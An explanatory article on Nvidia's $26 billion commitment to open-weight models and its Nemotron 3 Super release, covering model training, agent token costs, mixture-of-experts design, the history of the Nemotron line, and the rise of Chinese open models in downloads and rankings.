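# Nvidia's $26 billion for open AI models and the release of Nemotron 3 Super

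## Open-weight models, and what Nvidia announced in March 2026

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, also publishes language models under the name Nemotron. These models are open-weight, which means that Nvidia puts the trained models online and anyone can copy them, run them on their own machines and alter them. With ChatGPT and most other well-known AI services, the company keeps the model on its own servers and charges for access.

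On 11 March 2026, the technology magazine WIRED reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion over five years building open-weight models. The figure came from a financial filing, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans to WIRED in interviews, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. On the same day, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, a language model for software agents. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 model for agentic systems launches* (2026) described it as Nvidia's most capable model up to then.

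The magazine reported the $26 billion figure in March, but it had been public since November in Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 October 2025. The figure is a total of multi-year contracts for renting cloud computing capacity, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, and Nvidia said the capacity was for more than open models. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, Nvidia presents a successor to March's Nemotron 3 Super that is the same size and starts from the older model's parameters.

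The $26 billion is small next to Nvidia's revenue. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first used to draw images in video games and now do the calculations for services such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Fortune (2025) reported high demand for them among cloud companies. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, $26 billion is about three weeks' revenue, though it was nearer six weeks' when the filing came out.

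### How a language model is made and run

A language model is, in effect, an enormous formula that takes in text and gives a probability for everything that might come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its parameters, or weights. A rule that estimates the price of a flat as *a* times the floor area plus *b* has two parameters, and one finds good values for them by looking at flats that have already sold. Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion, by the count in Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). (The Decoder's account gave 128 billion. Nvidia's own documents all round to 120.)

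A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. "Unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful", depending on the model. In the basic method, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the whole formula again to get the next.

The parameters start as more or less random numbers, and training gives them useful values. Nvidia's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* describes three phases of training, which are typical of current models.

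Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token of an existing document, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. For example, after "The capital of France is", the probability of "Paris" goes up a little and that of "Lyon" goes down. Nvidia repeated this over 25 trillion tokens, drawn from a dataset of 10 trillion unique tokens, so the model processed much of the text more than once. At this stage, a model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

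Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same exercise to worked examples of the behaviour the developer wants. One example might pair a customer's question about a late parcel with the correct query to the order database and a polite reply. Nvidia trained Super on about 7 million such examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, the program can run the function on test lists and give one point if the results are right. Nvidia put Super through more than 1.2 million such attempts. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training.

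Running the finished model for users is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request, so inference can easily cost more than training for a busy model. Much of Super's design is an attempt to cut inference costs because of how agents work.

### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot waits for the user after each answer, while an agent can keep working. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools are ordinary programs, such as a search engine or a code runner. An agent fixing a bug will open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and try something else, perhaps dozens of times before it stops.

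The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the software around it resends the whole history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 50,000 tokens long by step 50, about the length of a short novel. By then the software has sent the model 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 and so on up to 50,000, a total of 1.275 million tokens. Doubling the job to 100 steps would roughly quadruple that total.

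How many more tokens agents use than chats depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its own data in 2025 that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and systems of several cooperating agents about 15 times as many. Nvidia also gave a figure of up to 15 times for multi-agent systems in its launch announcement for Super, and attributed it to the resending of histories. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each, and found that the average problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. These findings don't really conflict, because repairing whole code repositories is a much heavier load than most agent work. The multiple varies with the job, so none of these figures is a safe guide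 to a different one.

Bai and colleagues' findings about what makes up the cost probably generalize better. They found that input accounted for most of it, even with caching, which saves the model from reprocessing an unchanged history at each step. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive if it uses many more tokens to finish a job. Spending more on a given problem did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

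In its announcement, Nvidia said Super should ease two problems. "Context explosion" is the growth of the history, and the "thinking tax" is the expense of having a large model reason at every small step. Developers could avoid this expense by using a small model, but small models are worse at planning. Nvidia instead built a large model that does only as much computation per token as a small one.

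### Total and active parameters

In the older "dense" type of model, every token passes through every parameter. A mixture of experts divides some of the layers into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. Nvidia gives the example that Python code could go to different experts from SQL database queries. Training determines which tokens go to which experts, and the actual division is rarely that easy to interpret. Each of Super's mixture-of-experts layers has 512 experts, and the router picks 22 of them for each token.

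This is why the model has two sizes. It has about 120 billion parameters in total, of which about 12 billion are active, meaning they are used for any single token. Nvidia abbreviates this to "120B-A12B". About a tenth of the parameters are active, even though each token uses only 4% of the experts (22 of 512), because the parts of the network outside the experts run for every token.

Active parameters govern the cost of computing. Each one takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so Super needs about 24 billion operations for a token where a dense model of the same total size would need 240 billion. (The comparison leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text.)

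The model still needs enough memory for all its experts, because the next token may use any of them. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision, 120 billion parameters take up 240 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up 60, compared with 6 for a dense model of 12 billion parameters. Actual requirements are higher. LM Studio's *Nemotron 3 Super*, a download page for people who run models on their own computers, lists a minimum of 83 gigabytes for the smallest version, which rules out nearly all laptops. For its own 4-bit version, Nvidia (2026) lists a minimum of one B200, a data-centre GPU, or one DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer.

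As a first approximation, a model's active parameters determine how much computation it needs and its total parameters determine how much memory, but total size also affects speed. *Nemotron 3 Super* explains that a chip that must answer quickly often spends most of its time fetching expert weights from memory, and that when the experts sit on several chips, communication between the chips can become the bottleneck. If 100 users each needed one token and the router chose experts at random, about 99% of the experts in a layer would be used. The chip would then have to fetch nearly all of that layer's expert weights, though the work would be shared across 100 users. A mixture of experts therefore suits an operator with plenty of memory and many users better than a hobbyist with one machine.

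### Degrees of openness

People in the industry use "open" loosely, and the differences matter for what a user can do.

Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid service. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a current example, and The Decoder noted in March 2026 that Anthropic offered no open models. The customer sends text to the provider and receives text back. The provider sets the price, can retire the model, and handles whatever the customer sends. Selling access is how developers recoup the substantial cost of building these models, as Fortune (2026) observed. This largely explains why most developers do not give their best models away.

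An open-weight model is released as a set of files that users can download. The Chinese company Moonshot has offered Kimi K3.1 Pro this way since 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Users can run such a model without sending data to anyone, fine-tune it on private documents, and keep it indefinitely, because the developer has no practical way to recall copies. They usually cannot find out what text it was trained on or repeat the training. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reports that most models billed as open source are open only in this narrower sense, with their datasets and training process kept private.

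A few developers publish the training data and code as well. On 30 November 2026 Ai2, an American research institute, released five small models, which it describes in *Introducing Olmicro*. The release includes the data, the code and, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to trace when a model gained an ability and what data it had been trained on by then, which they cannot learn from the finished weights alone. Olmicro is limited by its size, as its largest model has 2.7 billion parameters, about a forty-fifth of Super's total. Ai2's larger Olmo 3 models reach 32 billion parameters and come with the same kind of material plus training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

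Nemotron 3 Super falls between Kimi and Olmicro in openness, and is closer to Olmicro. Nvidia released the weights, the training recipe and much of the training data, which is unusual for a model with 120 billion parameters.

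## 2023 to 2025: the first Nemotron models

Nvidia released the first Nemotron models in November 2023, more than two years before Nemotron 3 Super. They had 8 billion parameters and a standard design, and Nvidia offered them to companies that wanted to build their own chatbots. By autumn 2025, Nvidia had shrunk several much larger models from Meta and then moved to its own design, on which Super is based.

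The date and parameter count are a more reliable guide to a Nemotron model than its name, because Nvidia has reused both version numbers and size names. It called its 2023 models Nemotron-3 and its 2024 models Nemotron-4. In December 2025 it used the number 3 again for a new family, which Nvidia (2025) introduced as Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra, and in 2026 it announced a new Nemotron 4. The new families are unrelated to the old ones. The "Super" of 2025 has 49 billion parameters, while the one of March 2026 has 120 billion. There was also already an "Ultra" in 2025, with 253 billion.

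| Date | Model | Parameters | Tokens Nvidia trained it on | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Nemotron-3 8B | 8 billion | 3.8 trillion | From scratch |
| Feb 2024 | Nemotron-4 15B | 15.6 billion | 8 trillion | From scratch |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | From scratch |
| July 2024 | Minitron 8B | 8.3 billion | 94 billion | Nemotron-4 15B |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | Post-training only | Llama 3.1 70B |
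| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Nano | 8 billion | Post-training only | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Super | 49 billion | 40 billion, then post-training | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 253 billion | 153 billion, then post-training | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Apr 2025 | Nemotron-H 8B and 56B | 8 and 56 billion | 15 and 20 trillion | From scratch |
| Aug 2025 | Nemotron Nano 2 | 9 billion | 20 trillion, as a 12B model | Nvidia's own 12B |

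### Training from scratch, 2023 and 2024

The page for Nvidia's first Nemotron model, *Nemotron-3-8B-Base-4k*, on the download site Hugging Face describes it as "for enterprises to build custom LLMs". Nvidia trained the model for 19 days on 1,024 of its A100 chips, using text in 53 human languages and 37 programming languages. It could handle 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text, at a time. It scored 54.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In its launch post, Nvidia listed three further versions for chat and one for answering questions from a company's documents, and recommended customising them all with NeMo, its own software toolkit. Users had to accept an Nvidia community licence before downloading the model from Hugging Face. Microsoft (2023) told users on its Azure cloud to comply with a separate Nvidia product agreement.

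*Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes the next model. A given training budget allows either a larger model trained on less text or a smaller model trained on more, and the team chose the smaller model because it is cheaper to run. They aimed for the best general-purpose model that would fit on a single A100 or H100, and trained it on 8 trillion tokens in about 13 days, using up to 3,072 H100s. It scored 64.2 on MMLU and was especially strong in languages other than English.

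Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) recommends it especially for generating synthetic data, meaning text written by one model to train another. Nvidia found the freely licensed collections of post-training examples increasingly inadequate, and paying people to write new ones is slow and expensive. It therefore released three models that could work together: a base model and two versions built from it. The "Instruct" version wrote answers, and the "Reward" version rated them for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer can generate many answers and keep only those with high ratings. Nvidia had used this kind of process to train the Instruct model itself. Over 98% of the post-training data was synthetic, and people wrote or rated only about 20,000 of the examples.

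Nvidia's Open Model License suited this purpose because it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, including commercially, and also permits use of their output. Nvidia soon used Nemotron-4 340B to produce training data for the later model described in its *Nemotron-H* (2025), having it rewrite mathematical web pages as dialogues, for example between a teacher and a student. This turned 14 billion tokens into more than 100 billion, and in controlled experiments it raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, by 18 points.

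Nvidia used up to 6,144 H100s to train the model, and the time per training step implies that the first 8 trillion tokens took about twelve weeks. At 8 bits per parameter, the finished model takes up 340 gigabytes, so it needs a server with eight H100s to run.

### Pruning and distillation

Customers have machines of different sizes, so developers often publish a model in several sizes and train each from scratch. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) tried making smaller models by cutting down a large one. They started with Nemotron-4 15B and made models with 8 and 4 billion parameters, called Minitron.

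Nemotron-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, in which two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers combine information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. An attention layer contains a few dozen parallel units called heads, and a feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Many of the heads and neurons contribute little after training.

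Pruning removes such parts. The team ran 1,024 samples of text through the model and recorded the size of each head's and neuron's output. They then deleted the heads and neurons with the smallest outputs, along with the matching rows and columns in the parameter tables, which made the model smaller. Several shapes can meet the same size target, for example one with fewer heads or one with fewer neurons. The team retrained each promising shape on 1.8 billion tokens and continued with the best.

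Pruning damages the model, and distillation repairs most of the damage. Distillation retrains the pruned model, called the student, to give the same probabilities as the original, called the teacher. In ordinary pretraining, a model shown "The capital of France is" learns only that the next token was "Paris". As the teacher, Nemotron-4 gives a probability for each of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the student gets much more information from the same sentence.

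A standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of *p* times the natural logarithm of *p*/*q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for the token and *q* is the student's. It is zero only when the two models agree exactly. If the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and some other token 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

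In 2025 Nvidia pruned a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters in three ways. Pruning lowered one version's GSM8K score from 91.4 to 19.5, and distillation on about 7 billion tokens raised it back to 90.5.

The larger Minitron needed 94 billion tokens of retraining, a fortieth of what Nvidia had used for Nemotron-3 8B, and scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 54.7 for that model. Its 15-billion-parameter parent scored 66.6. This comparison overstates the benefit of pruning, because Minitron also benefits from the 8 trillion tokens used to train its parent. The compute needed to train the whole family is a fairer measure. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training models of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same number of tokens takes 27 units, but only a little over 15 if the two small ones are pruned from the large one. This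 agrees with the 1.8-fold saving that Muralidharan and colleagues report.

They also found that, after retraining, models with narrower layers did better than models with fewer layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports results consistent with this. It examined a 4-billion-parameter model that Nvidia had made by removing a continuous run of layers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia had distilled the model on about 94 billion tokens and the researchers fine-tuned it further, but it kept only 49% of the original accuracy on GSM8K and 34% on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. They call the result suggestive because the model's training differed in several ways from that in their own controlled experiments. Others have still used Nvidia's method. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for instance, applies it to a Polish model.

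### The Puzzle search

Minitron gives every layer of a given type the same width. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) lets every layer differ and chooses the cuts according to what they would save on a particular chip. Its main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The method has four steps.

1. **Build a library of replacement parts.** Each attention part has six options, from the original down to nothing at all. Each feed-forward part has nine, including versions with 75%, 50% or 10% of the original width. Nvidia trains each replacement separately, giving it the input that the original part would receive and adjusting it until the output is similar. About a billion tokens are enough.
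2. **Score each replacement.** Nvidia puts one replacement into the otherwise unchanged model and uses the KL divergence to measure how far the predictions move. It also measures running time and memory on the actual chip, because the number of calculations predicts speed poorly.
3. **Search for the best combination.** A program picks one option for every part so that the total damage is as small as possible within set limits on memory and time.
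4. **Distil the assembled model.** Up to this point, each replacement has only received input from original parts. Nvidia retrains the whole model on up to 45 billion tokens so that the replacements work together.

With 54 combinations for each of the 80 layers, there are about 10<sup>138</sup> possible models, far too many to test more than a tiny fraction. The search therefore relies on the assumption that the total damage from several replacements is the sum of the damage each causes alone. Choosing the parts then becomes a version of the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, and ordinary software finds good solutions within seconds. The assumption can't be exactly right, since an error in an early layer affects every later one, but the results suggest that it is good enough.

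The first large product was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-51B, which kept 98.4% of its parent's accuracy on average. The MMLU score fell only from 81.7 to 80.2, but the score for summarising news fell to 93% of the parent's. In a blind test, human raters found the two models about equally good.

Throughput per chip rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2, depending on the lengths of the input and output. The paper also reports a fivefold speed-up, but only over the original Llama running on one H100. At 8 bits per parameter, the original fills 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the attention cache, where data about earlier tokens is stored. The original performs much better when spread over four chips, and the gain on the same task falls to a factor of 2.17.

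### Llama-Nemotron: Nano, Super and Ultra

Nvidia also retrained Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, without shrinking it, to make Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. One version writes answers and another scores them, and Nvidia used both to prepare training data for its next models.

Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes three of these models, which Nvidia released under its Open Model License along with their post-training data. They are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. This wastes tokens on easy questions, so Nvidia let users turn reasoning on or off with the instruction "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off".

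Nano has 8 billion parameters, the same number as the Llama model it came from. Nvidia used Puzzle to cut Llama 3.3 70B to 49 billion parameters for Super, which runs on one H100, and Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion for Ultra, which runs on eight. According to Bercovich and colleagues, Ultra kept 99.5% of its parent model's accuracy after the Puzzle stage.

Puzzle had removed so many of Ultra's attention parts that 50 feed-forward layers were left in a row. A chip normally has to finish one layer before it starts the next, but *FFN Fusion* (2025) shows that 49 of the 50 could be merged into fewer, wider layers, whose parts a server can compute at the same time. The finished model responded 1.71 times as fast as the 405-billion-parameter original. After distillation and 88 billion tokens of additional pretraining, Ultra scored 88.1 on MMLU, against the original's 88.6, and 80.4 on a set of competition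 maths problems, against the original's 69.6. The gain in maths probably comes from the newer training data, since removing parts of a model does not add new abilities.

For post-training, Nvidia collected 33 million synthetic examples, about two thirds of them in maths. Most of the worked reasoning came from R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After training to imitate R1, Ultra scored 66.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which R1 scored 71.5. Reinforcement learning then raised Ultra's score to 76.0. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated Ultra the most capable open model, according to Nvidia.

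This stage took about 140,000 H100-hours, and Nvidia used it only on Ultra, partly because of limited resources. Small trials had suggested that Super would improve with three or four passes through its fine-tuning data, but Nvidia had the time and computing power for only one. Super did poorly at coding, scoring 45.5 on the LiveCodeBench test against 57.5 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Nvidia blamed an older version of its coding data.

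These models were only possible because Meta had published strong models to start from, and Meta later retreated from doing so.

### Nvidia's own design: Nemotron-H and Nano 2

Reasoning models made attention's demands on computation and memory a bigger problem. An attention layer's work for each new token grows in proportion to the length of the preceding text, as does the size of its cache. Puzzle could remove some attention layers from a model that had already been trained. For Nemotron-H, which Nvidia presented in April 2025, the company replaced most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers before training began. Mamba-2 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. The 8-billion-parameter version has 4 attention layers out of 52, and the 56-billion-parameter version has 10 out of 118.

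Such a model could be worse, since a summary loses detail, so Nvidia trained an ordinary Transformer of about the same size on the same data for comparison. Of 15 tests, the hybrid did better on 7, was within a point on 4, and lost by 1.3 to 2.9 points on the other 4, all in maths or coding. It averaged 64.0, against 63.7 for the Transformer. On a test with inputs of 131,072 tokens, the chat version of the hybrid scored 81.7, between Llama 3.1 8B at 77.7 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B at 84.4. This is good evidence that the change did little harm to accuracy at this size, although it rests mainly on one pair of models.

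The gain in speed was much larger. In Nvidia's tests, each model processed 65,536 tokens of input and generated 1,024 tokens of output. Nemotron-H 56B produced 2.4 times as many tokens per chip as Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B, and the 8-billion-parameter version produced 3 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Mamba-2 layers help most with long inputs, so the advantage would be smaller in shorter chats. Nemotron-H 56B also benefits from having fewer parameters than the two models it was compared with.

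Nvidia then combined Puzzle and Minitron to cut the 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion parameters, which made it another 20% faster. It wanted the model to fit on the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 gibibytes of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the original would have filled 29.5 gibibytes, leaving hardly any space for a long text. The final distillation used 63 billion tokens, about 1/300 as many as training from scratch, and the model's MMLU score fell from 84.2 to 83.6.

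Nvidia (2025) turned the design into a reasoning model in August with Nemotron Nano 2. Nvidia wanted it to handle 128,000 tokens on an A10G, a modest data-centre card with 22 gibibytes of memory. The company first trained a 12-billion-parameter model, whose parameters alone take up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits each, slightly more than the card holds. It then pruned and distilled this model to 9 billion parameters. Nano 2 matched or beat Qwen3-8B's accuracy on reasoning tests. It produced up to 6.3 times as many tokens per second as Qwen3-8B when reading 8,000 tokens and writing 16,000, and closer to three times as many in other settings with long outputs.

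Nvidia also released most of Nano 2's training data, including a pretraining collection of more than 6 trillion tokens. The company had used Chinese open-weight models to write part of it. Qwen models translated questions into 15 languages, and Qwen and DeepSeek models produced science problems and logic exercises.

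## 2025 to early 2026: Chinese open-weight models take the lead

The Qwen and DeepSeek models that Nvidia used to write training data in 2025 were among the best open-weight models available. As recently as July 2024, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed every open Chinese model, according to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (August 2025). By March 2026, when WIRED reported Nvidia's plan, Chinese models led on most measures, though the size of the lead varies widely by measure.

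### DeepSeek's R1 and Nvidia's share price

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek (2025) published it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and told developers they could train other models on its output.

R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives its score on AIME 2024, an American school maths competition, as 79.8%, against 79.2% for o1. R1 was slightly behind in programming contests and further behind on the science test GPQA-Diamond, with 71.5% against 75.7%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI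 o1*, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about a twenty-seventh as much.

DeepSeek taught R1 to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored them. DeepSeek then subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. An early version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning examples to make R1 readable.

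The reported cost alarmed investors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3, R1's base model, at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The reasoning stage added $294,000. These sums cover only computing time for the listed training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments. Interconnects calls the $5 million figure misleading as a guide to the cost of developing such a model.

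On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost roughly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Investors reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if a good model needed far fewer of them.

Nusca's newsletter also gave the opposite argument, based on the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. If the cost of running a model falls by 90% and companies respond by running it 20 times as much, they spend twice as much as before. Nvidia's sales kept growing, which fits this argument better than the investors' fear but doesn't show that cheap models caused the growth.

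### Qwen, and the makers of very large models

R1 was the most famous Chinese release, but Alibaba's Qwen models spread further. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, publishes models in many sizes, and the Qwen3 series of April 2025 alone grew to 66 models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and reached 942 million by March 2026, about twice Llama's 476 million. Licensing probably helped, because Llama users could need legal advice about whether Meta's licence allowed a particular use, while Alibaba and other Chinese developers adopted simpler terms already used for software.

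Small models account for much of Qwen's downloads. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. DeepSeek led among models above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads.

Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax also specialise in large models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active. Few people can run such a model themselves, so most use it through a hosting service, and downloads are a poor measure of its popularity. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In the year to November 2025, MiniMax's models handled 1.26 trillion tokens, Z.ai's 1.18 trillion and Moonshot's 0.92 trillion. DeepSeek's handled 14.37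 trillion, but it had a long head start, and its share of open-model traffic was shrinking by the end of that year.

Users of these services switch quickly. A model from the phone maker Xiaomi, released in December 2025, had 27% of the open-model traffic in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data by January. MiniMax's M2.1 at first had about four times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age, but it fell behind that model within 90 days.

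### Counting downloads and derivatives

Most evidence about adoption comes from download counts on Hugging Face, which are a poor measure of use. A bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one download to the count, while an automated test that fetches a model 100 times a day can add 100. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses but that the serving program vLLM downloads automatically during testing.

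Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models and counted every request for a model's files, after removing anomalous spikes from the older data. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

Longpre and colleagues used a stricter count, with one download per user per day and only for models less than a year old. They also included models for images, speech and video. By this count, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%. Independent users and online groups had more than half, partly because volunteers compress and repackage popular models, and downloads of a repackaged Qwen model count as the volunteer's.

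The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported much higher shares from the same project, 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. The difference is mostly due to method. The article gives China 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion in the paper's entire dataset, so its figures must include the repeated downloads that Longpre and colleagues removed. They probably also credit repackaged models to the original developer, because the share of independent users is much smaller.

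Derivatives are a better sign that someone has used a model. A derivative is a fine-tuned or otherwise adapted version uploaded to Hugging Face and labelled with the original model's name. Lambert and Brand excluded simple repackagings and anything with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in all. These figures exclude versions that companies fine-tune on private documents and don't publish, which may well be the commercially important ones.

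| Measure | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model downloads (Lambert and Brand) | Nov 2023 to Mar 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Downloads of all recent models, without repeats (Longpre and colleagues) | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | Feb 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| All OpenRouter traffic, open and closed (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 | 13.0% for open models | 13.7% for all non-Chinese open models |

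China was level or ahead among open models on all four measures, and the trend was in its favour. The last row puts that lead in context because it includes the closed models that most customers were paying for. Non-Chinese closed models had about 70% of OpenRouter's traffic, while Chinese open models rose from about 1% to nearly 30% in their best weeks. Lambert and Brand give Chinese models 72.7% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in January 2026, but if open models still had about a third of all traffic, that was only about a quarter of the total.

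OpenRouter's data is incomplete too, because it leaves out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen on their own servers. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it for this reason, and because it over-represents models that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

### Rankings and startups

Chinese open models led in quality before they led in downloads. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 passed the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. By August 2025, the top ten open models on Arena were all Chinese, as were the top three open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests.

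The lead in quality was smaller than the lead in adoption. Lambert and Brand find this unsurprising, since open models are free and developers tend to choose the best one, even if it is only slightly better. Both rankings have limits. Arena measures which answers people prefer in a chat, and a model that does well there can still be a poor agent. Model makers also tune their models for well-known tests. The Decoder observed in March 2026 that Chinese models often trailed the best Western ones by more on newer benchmarks than on older ones.

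The evidence about startups is thinner. Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* puts the share using Chinese tools at 80% of developers who build with open-source tools. That group excludes developers who use only closed models. If a third of all developers used open models, for example, the 80% would be about a quarter of all developers. According to the venture investor Tunguz, Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that he values at $50 billion, built on a Chinese open model because it was the best one available. Established companies were more cautious. The Decoder found no broad adoption of Chinese models in Western industry, where the trend was towards closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

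### Meta, OpenAI and Ai2

Meta had been almost alone among large American companies in regularly releasing its best models openly. Llama 4, released in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3, was not among the best models of its time. Meta's share of the open-model traffic in Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so people may still have been using Llama in smaller amounts. The fall began before Llama 4 came out, when DeepSeek's models took over much of the traffic. By March 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that future models might not be fully open.

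OpenAI moved in the other direction. On 5 August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2, as Lambert noted at the time. The two models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, had been downloaded 79 million times by spring 2026. Six months after release, the larger one had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. But both were much weaker than the models OpenAI sold, and by March 2026 Nemotron 3 Super had narrowly passed the larger one on the Artificial Analysis index.

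Ai2 released smaller, more open models, including the Olmo 3 series in November 2025. It had 14.8 million downloads by late March 2026, compared with 30.7 million for Nvidia and 8.6 million for IBM. Lambert and Brand compared the roughly 56 million downloads of these newer American developers with Qwen's 942 million. That comparison is a little unfair because the American count starts in August 2025. Qwen gained about 617 million downloads after that month, so the gap was closer to 11-fold than 17-fold.

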